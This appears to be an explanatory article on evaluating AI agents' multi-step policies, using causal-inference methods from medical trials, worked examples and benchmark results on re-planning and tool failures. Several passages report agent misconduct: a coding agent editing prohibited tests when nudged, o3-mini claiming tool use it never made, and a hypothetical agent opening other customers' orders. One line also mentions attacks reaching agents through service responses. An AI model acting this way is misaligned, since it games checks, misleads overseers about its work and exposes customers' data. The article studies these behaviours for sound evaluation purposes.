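# Evaluating the multi-step adaptive policies of AI agents

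## Why a sequence of decisions cannot be judged one action at a time

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as searches, database queries or file edits, and reading their results. Each result can change what the agent does next, so its success depends on how it responds to feedback as well as on the quality of individual choices. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating its rule for choosing actions, including what it does when a search returns nothing or a payment fails. Statisticians have studied how to evaluate such rules since the 1980s, mainly for medicine, where doctors adjust a treatment to the patient's response. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI agents.

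### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, executes the model's tool calls, passes back the results, and applies any fixed rules, such as a limit on retries. The model then chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Google Research's *ReAct* set this pattern in 2022 by prompting a language model to cycle through written reasoning, an action such as "search", and an observation of the result.

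One execution of a task from start to end is a run, and its record is a trajectory. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write a trajectory as

(o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

where each *a* is an action and each *o* is something the agent gets to read, such as a user's message or a tool's output. They argue that evaluation has to measure this whole sequence.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to send an order to a different address. The agent looks up the order (a₁) and reads that it has not shipped (o₁). It submits the new address (a₂) and receives an error about a missing postcode (o₂). The agent can now retry by submitting the same address again, or re-plan by changing its intended next step and asking the customer for the postcode. Upreti and colleagues treat this difference as the test of whether an agent adapts at all within a session.

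*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that reading results along the way helps. It compares an agent that writes its full plan in advance with one that decides step by step. The advance planner matched 58% of the steps in a human reference solution, and the step-by-step agent matched 82%. In one task, the advance planner left out a necessary change of travel mode to "foot". The paper attributes this to the planner being unable to predict what it would encounter. However, these percentages measure how closely an agent's steps matched a human's, and an agent can finish a task by a different route.

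### Histories, policies and their values

At each decision the agent has a history, which is everything observed in the run so far, including its own earlier actions:

Hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each history to an action. The agent's own policy is the model's natural way of choosing actions, which an evaluator can watch but does not control. An assigned policy is a rule the evaluator imposes through the harness, such as "after an error, ask the model for a new plan".

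For evaluation, the rule should take the whole history as its input. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of agents with large sets of tools, describes the next action as a function of the latest observation and the agent's internal state. That is a reasonable model of the agent, but an evaluator usually cannot see the internal state. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by defining policies on the recorded history alone and treating the agent as a black box.

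Let Y be the final outcome of a run, for example 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A potential outcome is the value Y would take under a particular choice. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, write Y(a) for the outcome if the system were set to option *a*. For any one run, an evaluator sees only the outcome of the option taken, so logs can mislead. In the paper's example, a router sends harder questions to a larger model, and a plain comparison of the logged results then makes the larger model look worse than it is.

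The same idea extends from a single choice to a whole rule. Y(π) is the outcome of a run in which every decision follows π, and the policy value is its average over runs:

V(π) = E[Y(π)]

A policy is a rule with branches, and its value is an average over all of them. Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a lecture from the University of North Carolina, illustrate this with ADAPT-R, a trial on keeping HIV patients in care. One policy in the trial sends every patient text messages, adds a transport voucher for those who lapse from care, and continues the messages for the rest. Its value is the probability of viral suppression after two years if every patient followed that rule. The lecturers contrast this with the similar-sounding question of what would happen if everyone received messages, lapsed, and then received the voucher. Answering that question would require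 forcing patients to lapse, which the trial did not do. Likewise, the value of an agent's policy to "re-plan after an error" includes the runs without errors, weighted by how often they occur.

### A worked example

An action can affect the outcome of a run long after its immediate result is known. It may change the environment, as when an agent overwrites a file it will need later. It may remove options, as when an agent cancels an order and can no longer amend it. It may also change the information the agent uses to re-plan. The following constructed example isolates this last effect.

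An agent can begin a task with action A or action B. Action A succeeds at once in 60% of runs. Retrying succeeds in 20% of the failed runs, and re-planning succeeds in 25%. Action B succeeds at once in only 50% of runs, and retrying succeeds in just 10% of the failed runs. But B fails with an informative error message, and re-planning using that message succeeds in 70% of the failed runs.

If *p* is the rate of immediate success and *r* is the share of failures that the follow-up rescues, the value of each policy is

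V = p + (1 − p) × r

| First action | After a failure | Calculation | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | retry | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 | 0.68 |
| A | re-plan | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.70 |
| B | retry | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B | re-plan | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.70 | 0.85 |

The same arithmetic applies in behavioural medicine. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)* (Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2017) discusses a weight-loss programme that starts everyone on a mobile app and adds coaching for people who lose less than half a pound a week. The programme's mean result is a weighted average of the results for people who respond to the app and people who do not.

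An evaluator who scores the first action by its immediate result picks A, by ten percentage points. But the best and worst of the four policies both start with B, so whether B is the better first action depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the agent re-plans after a fraction *q* of its failures and retries after the rest. Starting with A is then worth 0.68 + 0.02*q*, and starting with B is worth 0.55 + 0.30*q*. The two are equal at *q* ≈ 0.46, so B is the better start only if the agent re-plans after more than about 46% of its failures.

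Testing one change at a time can miss a large gain from combining two changes. Suppose a team's harness currently uses A and retries. Replacing A with B lowers success from 0.68 to 0.55, so the team discards B. Replacing the retry with re-planning raises success from 0.68 to 0.70, a gain that a modest test could easily fail to detect. The team could not guess from either result that making both changes would add 17 points.

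Finding the best policy means working backwards. Re-planning is the better option after either action fails, rescuing 0.25 of the runs that fail after A and 0.70 of those that fail after B. Carrying these figures back to the first decision makes A worth 0.70 and B worth 0.85. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) calls the quantity carried back the "optimal benefit-to-go", the best average outcome still achievable from a given point. The rates are known here only by construction, and estimating all four values for a real agent requires a trial that randomises runs again after a failure.

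### Why the best second step depends on the first

In the example, B's error message makes re-planning effective. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, describes how a first medical treatment can likewise make a later one more effective. Patients with alcohol dependence start on either medication or intensive cognitive behavioural therapy. Those who respond to the therapy may have learned how to use counselling, so that telephone counselling helps them afterwards, while those who responded to medication gain nothing from it. Therapy may then be the better start even if both treatments produce the same number of responders.

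Selection can have a similar effect and is much harder to spot. In Murphy's numerical illustration, half the patients lead highly structured lives and half lead chaotic ones, but the researchers do not observe which. Among patients who do not respond to their first treatment, stepping it up leads to abstinence on 30% of days for those with structured lives and 10% for those with chaotic ones. Switching to the other treatment gives 20% and 15%, respectively. These four figures do not depend on which treatment came first, but the mix of patients who fail to respond does. Medication fails for 30% of both groups, whereas therapy fails for 10% of the structured patients and 50% of the chaotic ones.

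The patients who don't respond to medication are therefore an even mix, and stepping up works better for them than switching (20 versus 17.5). Of the patients who don't respond to therapy, five-sixths are chaotic, and for this group switching works better (15.8 versus 13.3). The best second step depends on which treatment came first, even though the first treatment did not change how any individual would respond to the second. Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's fallacy.

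With agents, task difficulty can have the same effect as the chaotic life. If one action solves nearly all the easy tasks, its failures will be mostly hard tasks, and re-planning may rescue few of them. An evaluator who measured how often re-planning works after A fails could therefore not assume the same rate after B fails, even if the agent re-planned in the same way. Murphy concludes that researchers generally need to observe final outcomes after every combination of first and second treatment.

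### Where the idea comes from

Neyman introduced the idea of a potential outcome for randomised studies of a fixed treatment, and Rubin extended it to data from outside experiments, as Murphy recounts in the 2003 paper. Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies with a sustained exposure period*, extended it to treatments that change over time, and later described this work as an extension of "point treatment" theory. Workers who leave a job are no longer exposed to its hazards, and workers in poor health are more likely to leave. When past exposure also affects who leaves, leaving is both a result of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure. Robins showed that standard analyses may then underestimate the harm, whether or not they adjust for leaving. When he reanalysed data on copper smelter workers, he found an adverse effect of arsenic on overall and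 lung cancer mortality that the standard methods had failed to detect. Similarly, an AI agent's error message results from one action and prompts the next.

Robins's theory made it possible to estimate the effect of a given rule. The search for the best rule came later, and *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) names Murphy's 2003 paper and a 2004 paper by Robins as the pioneering works. Murphy defined a dynamic treatment regime as a list of decision rules, one per time interval, for fitting treatment to a person's changing status. Her motivating case was Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Each semester, its staff scored every family's functioning and used the score to set the number of home visits for the next semester. Families scoring 8 or less got 16 visits, those scoring 9 to 16 got 8, and the rest got 4. The staff had very little guidance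 on where to set those thresholds, and Murphy wanted to estimate good ones from data.

The procedure of working backwards is a version of an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957. It had long been used in engineering, where the rules are called feedback control policies. Engineers could often assume that they knew how the system would respond to each decision. Murphy contributed a method for cases where nobody knows this and the researcher has only data. Behavioural scientists call the same set of rules an "adaptive intervention". *Advancing the science of adaptive interventions*, a guide from d3c, a University of Michigan research centre, lists questions for researchers, including whether a later treatment undoes the benefit of an earlier one and which first treatment yields information that improves the choice of the second. Action B in the worked example answers the latter question.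 *A case study of SMART attributes* (2016) adds that trials of a single decision cannot detect such effects.

The framework now covers agents too. Frauen and colleagues describe tool-using agents as sequential decision processes, and Sawarni and colleagues define policy value for them in the notation given above. They point out that an intervention in a run can change the number of later opportunities to intervene, so a policy's value is not in general the sum of the effects of separate interventions.

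### Step scores in current practice

Scoring one action at a time is nonetheless common, particularly for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. According to *GUI-Shepherd* (2025), most work on evaluating these agents compares single actions with an expert's recorded ones. In the Meta study *DigiData* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues tested how far such scores can be trusted. To compute step accuracy, they showed each agent the goal and one screenshot from a human demonstration, asked for the next action, and counted it as correct if it matched the human's closely enough. The agent never faced the consequences of its own choices. They then ran the same agents on live apps, and people judged whether each run reached its goal.

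Step accuracy and task completion ranked some agents differently. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, had a step accuracy of 49.2% and completed 39.2% of the tasks. The researchers' own smallest model had a higher step accuracy, 67.6%, but completed only 35.0%. Their two larger models tied at 70.7% on steps, but the smaller of the two completed 44.3% of tasks and the larger 42.1%. Across all the models, step accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human judgements of success, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o judging whole runs. Step accuracy is therefore still informative, and Sun and colleagues regard it as a convenient proxy during development.

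Delayed effects may not explain these reversals. The researchers had trained their own models on demonstrations collected in the same way as the test demonstrations, which may have taught the models to match the annotators' habits without making them better at finishing tasks. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) raises this problem, noting that a task may have several valid routes while the reference records only one. It also notes that errors do not accumulate when every step starts from a correct screen, which inflates the score of an agent that would have gone wrong early on. *UItron* (2025), by contrast, reports that the same models scored consistently higher in live environments than in offline tests. It suggests that live agents could recover from mistakes, whereas a single wrong step offline fails the whole task. A step score can therefore overrate agents that make uncorrectable errors and underrate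 agents that are good at recovering.

### When a single-action score is enough

The formula for policy value also shows when none of this matters. It can be rearranged as

V = r + (1 − r) × p

If the rescue rate *r* is the same after both actions, and below 1, the action with the higher immediate success *p* always has the higher value. A one-step task has no follow-up, so *r* is zero and the policy value equals *p*. Upreti and colleagues give the example of a summariser that makes a single model call and so has little use for adaptive behaviour.

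A longer task can also meet the condition if what happens after a failure does not depend on which action failed. Suppose the harness hands every failed run to a person who completes 90% of them. Then A is worth 0.96 and B is worth 0.95, so the immediate score ranks them correctly, although it exaggerates the gap. The condition is stricter than it looks because A and B may fail on different tasks, and the person has to do equally well on both sets.

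Even when only one follow-up is possible, immediate results can favour the worse first action. Murphy notes that an ordinary trial of first treatments finds the best start if only a single standard treatment can follow, but such a trial compares long-term outcomes. If re-planning were the only option after a failure, an evaluator could compare long-term outcomes in a simple two-way test and would find 0.70 for A and 0.85 for B. The immediate results would still favour A.

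## Defining the decision points, the options and the outcome

The worked example came with two first actions, two follow-ups and a clear definition of success. A real agent can do almost anything at any moment, so the evaluator has to supply this structure before running a test. The task has five steps:

1. Name the policy under test and the policy to compare it with.
2. Define the eligible decision points, which are the moments in a run when the policy can act.
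3. List the options at each decision point.
4. State what information the policy may use to choose between them.
5. Define the final outcome, including how to score runs that stall or end early.

The harness should recognise decision points automatically. Sawarni and colleagues used proposed tool calls in two of their experiments and failed code submissions in a third. They fixed these definitions in advance, though the number of decision points varied from run to run. The definition should also cover small cases, such as an agent proposing several tool calls in one turn, which they counted as a single decision point in one experiment. Other useful moments, such as an agent contradicting itself, depend on the meaning of the text. Sawarni and colleagues leave these for future work because detecting them may require another model, which researchers would first have to validate.

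A policy may use only what the harness has recorded so far. This is easy to get wrong because whether a run needed help often becomes clear only at the end. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn rules for stopping a coding agent that is heading for failure. They label complete runs in hindsight, but the rules use only the history up to the current step. One rule fires when a tool call fails and the agent has just repeated an earlier action. Neither sign is conclusive, since successful runs also contain occasional failures and repeats. In a test on software bugs, the learned rules reduced the amount of text the model read and wrote by 34%, but they also fired in 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention.

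### The agent's own policy and assigned policies

The policy under test can be the agent's own or one that the evaluator assigns, and results for one do not carry over to the other. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) studied an assigned policy. Its harness divides a web task into subgoals and uses a separate model call to check whether the agent has met each one. If the agent keeps failing, the harness prompts it to decide whether the plan is salvageable and then to write either the remaining steps or a new plan. One round of this substantially improved task success. This is good evidence that re-planning on cue helps these agents, but no evidence that they would have re-planned unprompted, because the checker detected the failure and the harness told them how to respond.

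A constructed example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two agents each rescue 70% of failed runs when they re-plan and 10% when they retry. Left alone, one agent re-plans after 90% of its failures and the other after 10%. Their own policies then rescue

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.64

0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.16

If the harness forces a re-plan after all failures, both agents rescue 70% of them, so a trial of forced re-planning would show no difference between the agents. That result is correct for a company whose harness always forces a re-plan, but badly wrong for one that lets its agents decide when to re-plan.

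The example assumes that re-planning works equally well whether or not the agent is prompted to do it, which may be false. A prompt alerts the agent to a problem it might otherwise have missed. But an agent may choose to re-plan mainly when the error message contains useful information. Its success rate in those runs would then overstate how well forced re-planning works after uninformative errors.

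To measure unprompted re-planning, the evaluator needs a group of runs in which the harness passes on only the error. The evaluator can then count how often the agent changes its next steps, using a definition that can be checked against the record, such as "the next call uses a different tool or different arguments". The average outcome across all these runs estimates the value of the agent's own policy.

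An assigned policy still leaves most decisions to the agent. A rule about failed lookups does not cover how the agent words its questions or when it ends the conversation, so the policy's value depends on the rule, the model and the harness together. The agent may also ignore the rule. For example, an agent told to re-plan might write a new plan and then repeat the same call. The evaluator should keep such runs in their assigned group, because dropping them would leave a selected set of runs, perhaps with easier tasks, and undo the benefit of randomising.

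### Four things to randomise

Evaluators can randomise the feedback an agent receives, the response to that feedback, outside review of the agent's actions, or a component of the system.

| What varies at random | Question | Example for an order lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Does the agent adapt to it? | Return "invalid number" in some runs and "service unavailable" in others |
| Response option | Is re-planning better than retrying here? | After a failure, repeat the call or ask for a new plan |
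| Outside review | When does it help? | Send half of the proposed cancellations to a reviewer |
| Component or model | Which system is better? | Give the same requests to two models |

When the feedback varies, the agent must remain free to choose its response. Upreti and colleagues propose inserting syntax, capability and semantic errors into tool outputs and checking whether the agent's response depends on the type of error. An adaptive agent might correct its formatting after a syntax error but switch tools if the first one lacks the capability it needs. They have not run this test, but benchmarks of controlled tool failures take a similar approach.

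Sawarni and colleagues randomised the feedback given to a coding agent to study an unwanted kind of adaptation. Some of the agent's problems came with contradictory tests. After each of its first five failed submissions, the agent received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. This suggests that the agent was easier to mislead late in a run, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

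When the harness chooses the response option at random, instead of the agent choosing it, the evaluator learns which option works better. That depends on the decision point. Retrying makes sense after a temporary outage, but a request with a digit missing from the order number will fail every time. An evaluator who pools the two situations gets an average that may be wrong for both.

With outside review, the agent proposes an action, and a person or another model may check it before the agent acts. In a simulated shop, Sawarni and colleagues sent a random half of an agent's proposed tool calls to a reviewing model, which could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. When the agent ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model, reviewing order cancellations and item changes improved task success, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. A company can use estimates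 like these, which statisticians call blip effects, to decide where to spend a limited reviewing budget.

The last option is to randomise the model, its instructions or its tools. An evaluator should change these one at a time or randomise each independently, since otherwise an improvement caused by a better prompt may be attributed to the model. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents in commercial use, applies the same principle to diagnosing failures. Where feasible, the method replays a failed case while varying the model, the written instructions and the tools independently. If this does not isolate the cause, the case stays labelled "multi-cause" or "unknown". Separating the causes is meant to keep developers from training a model to work around a broken tool.

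### Scoring the final outcome

A policy's value is only as meaningful as the method used to score the final outcome. The most direct method is to check the state that the run leaves behind, such as the records in a database or the behaviour of a program. In *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool for re-running failed agent runs with one step changed, Shah (2026) prefers such rule-based scoring for any result that people will rely on, because a model acting as judge adds noise. However, a final-state check covers only what its designer thought to inspect.

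Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, so it can reveal improvements that a pass-or-fail score would hide. ToolSandbox, a benchmark set in a simulated phone, scores how closely a run meets a list of requirements, and gives zero if the agent triggers a predefined failure condition. Averages of these scores are harder to interpret. An agent that half-completes every task can score 50, the same as an agent that fully completes half the tasks, even though its work may be of no use to a customer. Sawarni and colleagues found that reviewing calls to one timestamp tool added 6.9 points to the ToolSandbox score, but the gain could have come from more completed tasks or from higher partial credit on incomplete ones.

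Another approach is to compare the agent's actions with a reference sequence, but the agent may take a different valid route, as *Mobile-Agent-v3* pointed out. In a study of web agents, Aghzal and colleagues compared the agents' plans with human ones before and after re-planning. For plans in a formal planning language, the share of human steps with an exact match fell from 68% to 59% after re-planning, and the share missing altogether rose from 2% to 15%. Re-planning nevertheless improved task success, so an evaluator relying on the reference would have wrongly concluded that it made the agents worse.

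Instead of using a single reference, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several plans for each task and keeps only the milestones that appear in a majority of them. Agents can reach these milestones by different routes, and a judge scores the stages in between. Compared with judging whole runs, this method gave an improvement of more than 85% in the paper's measure of how well the scores separated four models, but wider separation does not show that the scores are more accurate.

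Step-level scores are finer still, but they can rank agents differently from task completion, as the previous section showed, and can also miss real differences. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) could not distinguish a base model from its fine-tuned versions using single model calls, so it compared whole runs instead.

Step scores also depend on rules about what counts as an error. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), human annotators did not penalise individual failed searches, which they regarded as normal exploration. They also excluded runs that failed solely because a search tool kept timing out, since the fault lay with the tool. Excluding those runs is reasonable in a study of agents' mistakes, but they would be the most important runs in a study of how agents respond to broken tools.

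### When a correct result comes from an unsafe route

Suppose an agent cannot find a customer's order, so it tries neighbouring order numbers until one matches. It then changes the right address. The run passes a check of the final state, even though the agent opened several other customers' orders.

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators in critical fields should score the process as well as the answer. They wrote yes-or-no checklists for 20 research tasks, with questions such as whether the agent consulted a source or used a calculator, and gave more weight to the riskier omissions. On one task about motor racing, GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer but scored 84 out of 100 because it added up the points without the required tool. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. On the 15 tasks from an existing benchmark,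 o3-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4.1-mini (40% versus 33%) but had a much lower process score (44 versus 70). Among other problems, o3-mini's output sometimes described using a tool when it had not used one.

Fifteen tasks are too few to rank models, but enough to show that the two scores measure different things. Process scores are easiest to justify when a step matters in itself, as checking a customer's identity does. They are harder to justify for the calculator rule, which is a precaution against errors that did not occur.

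Process scores can also bias a comparison of policies. If a checklist gives a point for writing a new plan after an error, a policy that requires new plans will score higher whether or not those plans help. It is safer to count a few serious violations as failure, as ToolSandbox does, and report other process measures separately. When the violation itself is the concern, it can be the outcome, as in the coding experiment with contradictory tests.

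### Model judges that read transcripts

When no simple rule can capture an outcome, evaluators often have a language model judge it from the transcript. The judge's reliability depends on the question. On factual checklist questions, Gritta and colleagues found that their best judge agreed with human annotators 96–98% of the time and their worst 74–91%.

Agreement with humans is a better test of a judge than consistency. The judge in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* agreed with itself on 93% of its decisions about types of failure, but it could have repeated the same mistakes. The study also withheld the outcome of successful runs from the judge, so that it would not excuse errors because the task had passed. An evaluator comparing policies should likewise hide from the judge which policy each run followed, as far as the transcript allows.

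A judge's errors distort a comparison even when its error rates are the same for every policy. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 0.68 and 0.85, and the judge classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly. The measured rates will be 0.644 and 0.78, which shrinks the gap from 17 points to 13.6. Error rates that differ between policies are worse, because they can create a gap between equally good policies. Suppose a re-planning policy and a retrying policy both have a true success rate of 0.68, but elaborate new plans lead the judge to pass 30% of the re-planning policy's failed runs instead of 10%. The measured rates will be 0.708 for re-planning and 0.644 for retrying, a false advantage of about six points.

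Judges do much worse when asked which step caused a failure. They are usually asked to find the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The standard test is Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures by groups of cooperating agents. The best accuracy originally reported on it was about 14%, according to Shah. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for three recent models used as judges. Its own method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones and then traces how errors spread.

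| Test set | Judge reads the transcript once | Best result with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When (184 runs) | 15–18% | 53% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | 68–72% | 80% |

On the original benchmark, newer models that read the transcript once barely improve on the old figure, and most of the progress comes from more structured methods. Other results are in a similar range. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46% on the benchmark's automatically generated agent systems and 29% on its hand-built ones, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 42% across 869 runs from several benchmarks. However, in tests by Deng and colleagues, judges that read the transcript once came within three steps of the annotated error in 61–73% of the Who&When runs.

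The much higher scores on *Who&When Pro* are probably partly due to how its creators made the labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. The correct answer is therefore known, whereas annotators of a natural failure may reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot. Even on this benchmark, the simple judges named the type of error correctly in only 24–28% of runs.

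Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Whether a step is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but a transcript records only what did happen. A judge reading the transcript therefore cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Testing whether a step caused the failure requires changing that step and re-running the agent from there.

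Counting labels over many runs does not solve the problem. In one collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled test cases used that route, so the high share is not evidence of a particular weakness. Transcript judges can suggest which decision points to study, but an experiment is needed to show that a different decision would have helped.

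### A specification for a failed order lookup

The following specification is for a constructed test of a shop's customer-service agent. Customers ask the agent to change or cancel orders, and it has to find each order first. The lookup tool sometimes times out and sometimes reports that no order exists.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Policy under test | After "not found", ask the agent for a new plan. After a timeout, repeat the call once, and ask for a new plan if it times out again. |
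| Comparison | The agent's own policy: the harness passes on the error and adds nothing. |
| Fixed in both groups | Model version, instructions, tools, simulated customers and a limit of 30 tool calls |
| Decision points | The first two failed lookups in a run, after the tool's reply and before the agent's next action. Several lookups in one turn count as one decision point. |
| Options | Pass on the error unchanged; repeat the identical call; pass on the error and ask for a new plan |
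| Information the policy may use | The error message and the number and type of earlier failures |
| Information it may not use | Whether the order really exists, and anything that happens later in the run |
| Final outcome | 1 if the database shows exactly the change the customer requested and the agent checked the customer's identity before opening any order; otherwise 0 |
| Early endings | A run that reaches the limit scores 0. So does one that the agent hands to a human, since the test concerns what the agent can do alone. |
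| Secondary measures | Other customers' orders opened, tool calls used, and how often the agent re-plans unprompted in the comparison group |

A team could reasonably make other choices. For example, a shop with plenty of human staff might count a prompt handover as a success, which could reverse the ranking of the two policies. The shop should decide what counts as a success before seeing any results.

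The two policies behave identically in runs without a failed lookup, which dilutes the difference between their values. If 40% of runs include a failed lookup and the new policy raises success in those runs by 20 percentage points, its value is only 8 points higher.

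## Testing re-planning with controlled tool failures

A test like the one above depends on lookups failing. Natural failures may be rare, and the evaluator often cannot tell what caused them or whether the task was still possible. Fault injection avoids both problems by having the evaluator make a tool fail or return wrong information at a chosen point and observe how the agent responds. Because the evaluator designed the fault, they know which responses could have worked.

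### Setting up a fault

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the tool call that will fail.
2. Choose what the agent will see: an explicit error, a wrong result that looks normal, or a result that is stale or incomplete.
3. Decide how long the fault lasts. A temporary fault clears if the agent tries again, and a permanent one affects every call to that tool.
4. Decide whether another route to the goal exists.
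5. Run the agent, and record its actions after the fault and the final state.

The first step is harder than it sounds because agents take different routes, and one that happens to avoid the broken tool never has to recover. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a benchmark called ToolMaze by assigning the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The first one the agent calls fails, and the others keep working. Every model also receives the same false response for a given task.

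The evaluator must also decide whether the failing call takes effect. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does not execute the call when it shows the agent an explicit error. When it silently corrupts a result, the call executes as usual and only the result shown to the agent changes.

They also warn against leaving the third and fourth steps to chance. If a random fault happens to clear, an agent that retries everything looks robust, and if it persists, an agent that retried sensibly looks poor. They therefore assign each run to one of three scenarios, in which the original route still works, the agent has to switch tools, or the task is impossible.

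### Which response is right

| What happened | Right response |
|---|---|
| A read fails with "service unavailable" | Retry a limited number of times |
| A tool has been withdrawn, but another provides the same data | Re-route to the other tool |
| A tool has been withdrawn, and nothing can replace it | Stop and report which step failed |
| A lookup fails because the customer's order number is missing a digit | Ask the customer |
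| A result is impossible, such as a negative stock count | Query again; if it is still wrong, re-route or stop |
| A result looks plausible but may be stale or incomplete | Check it against another source, or report the doubt |
| A request to change a record gets no reply | Check whether the change took effect before repeating it |

An explicit error often indicates how long the problem will last. For example, ToolMaze uses "gateway timeout" as a temporary error and "tool permanently removed" as a permanent one. When a tool silently returns a wrong result, the agent cannot tell whether the fault is temporary or permanent until it queries again. The right response is then a short policy of repeating the query and choosing the next step based on the second result.

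The last row of the table matters because retrying can cause damage. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded model requests through several versions of a harness, and dropped or delayed the reply after the requested change had taken effect. A simple harness repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials, while one that kept a record of its actions and worked with a target system that recognised duplicates never repeated it. The experiment tested the software's safeguards and involved no re-planning by the model, but it shows why an evaluator should check the final state for duplicates.

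ToolMaze accepts three kinds of recovery: retrying, taking another route and stopping when the task is impossible. It gives no credit for asking the user, so a test of the shop's agent would need extra cases that only the customer can resolve.

### ToolMaze

ToolMaze crosses four task structures with four types of fault. Its 400 tasks use a set of 270 simulated tools for travel, finance, shopping and similar purposes. Zhu and colleagues had a language model lay out each task as a graph of tool calls, listed every valid route through it, and only then generated a user's request to match. There are 100 tasks of each structure:

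- a single chain of calls with no alternatives
- a chain in which one step has a direct substitute
- a chain in which one step has alternatives that each require several tools
- a longer task, averaging 11 calls, with several such choices

The faults are a temporary error, a permanent error, a temporary wrong result and a permanent wrong result. Each task also has a fault-free version, bringing the total to 2,000 test cases. Nine models attempted these cases with a standard prompt. They also attempted the faulted cases with a prompt that included a warning about tool failures and instructions to check whether results made sense and to stop and report if no tool could complete a step.

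| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults, standard prompt | Success with faults, warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 27.3% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 31.1% | 40.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 19.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 16.9% | 23.9% |
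| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.0% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.5% | 16.9% | 19.3% |

These averages combine faults with very different recovery rates. Under the warning prompt, the models made a valid recovery from 81% of temporary errors but only 38% of permanent ones. For wrong results, they did so in about 28% of temporary cases and about 18% of permanent ones. The models therefore did best when retrying could fix an explicit error. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents trust corrupted results too readily.

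Task structure also matters, because swapping one tool for another is much easier than building a new sequence of steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the warning and met a permanent error, it succeeded in 70% of tasks with a direct substitute, but only 35% of those where the alternative required several tools.

The models did worst when they should have stopped. On single chains with a permanent error, every model succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases under the standard prompt. However, that prompt instructed agents to complete every sub-task and didn't mention stopping, so some of them may have failed because they followed it. With the warning, Gemini's success rate on these cases rose from 9% to 60%. The standard prompt comes closer to measuring an agent's own policy, because the warning partly specifies what the agent should do.

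Zhu and colleagues also compared the six open-weight models by size. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. They infer that scaling alone does little to improve re-planning. The evidence for this is thin, because there are only six models, and they come from several developers and differ in more than size.

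### Whether new plans and advice help

ToolMaze's warning raised success, but it combined several instructions, any of which could have been responsible. A more direct test is to compare outcomes with and without a revised plan. Aghzal and colleagues did this on 104 live-website tasks, using their web agents that re-planned when cued. Task success, as judged by a language model, and the share of subgoals completed both rose for all three models tested when the agents revised their plans.

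This is encouraging, but the re-planned runs also got another attempt. Some might have succeeded by retrying the old plan, especially on websites that load unpredictably. To isolate the value of the new plan, a comparison group would need the same extra attempt with the old plan.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The agents worked in a private installation of GitLab, an application for managing software projects. They had to read some files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result. When an agent tried to finish with steps outstanding, the harness could give it one more turn. One group received advice that listed the unfinished steps, and another received a neutral reminder that it could revise its answer. The main experiment had 1,944 planned runs, including fault-free controls and a third group that received an older form of advice.

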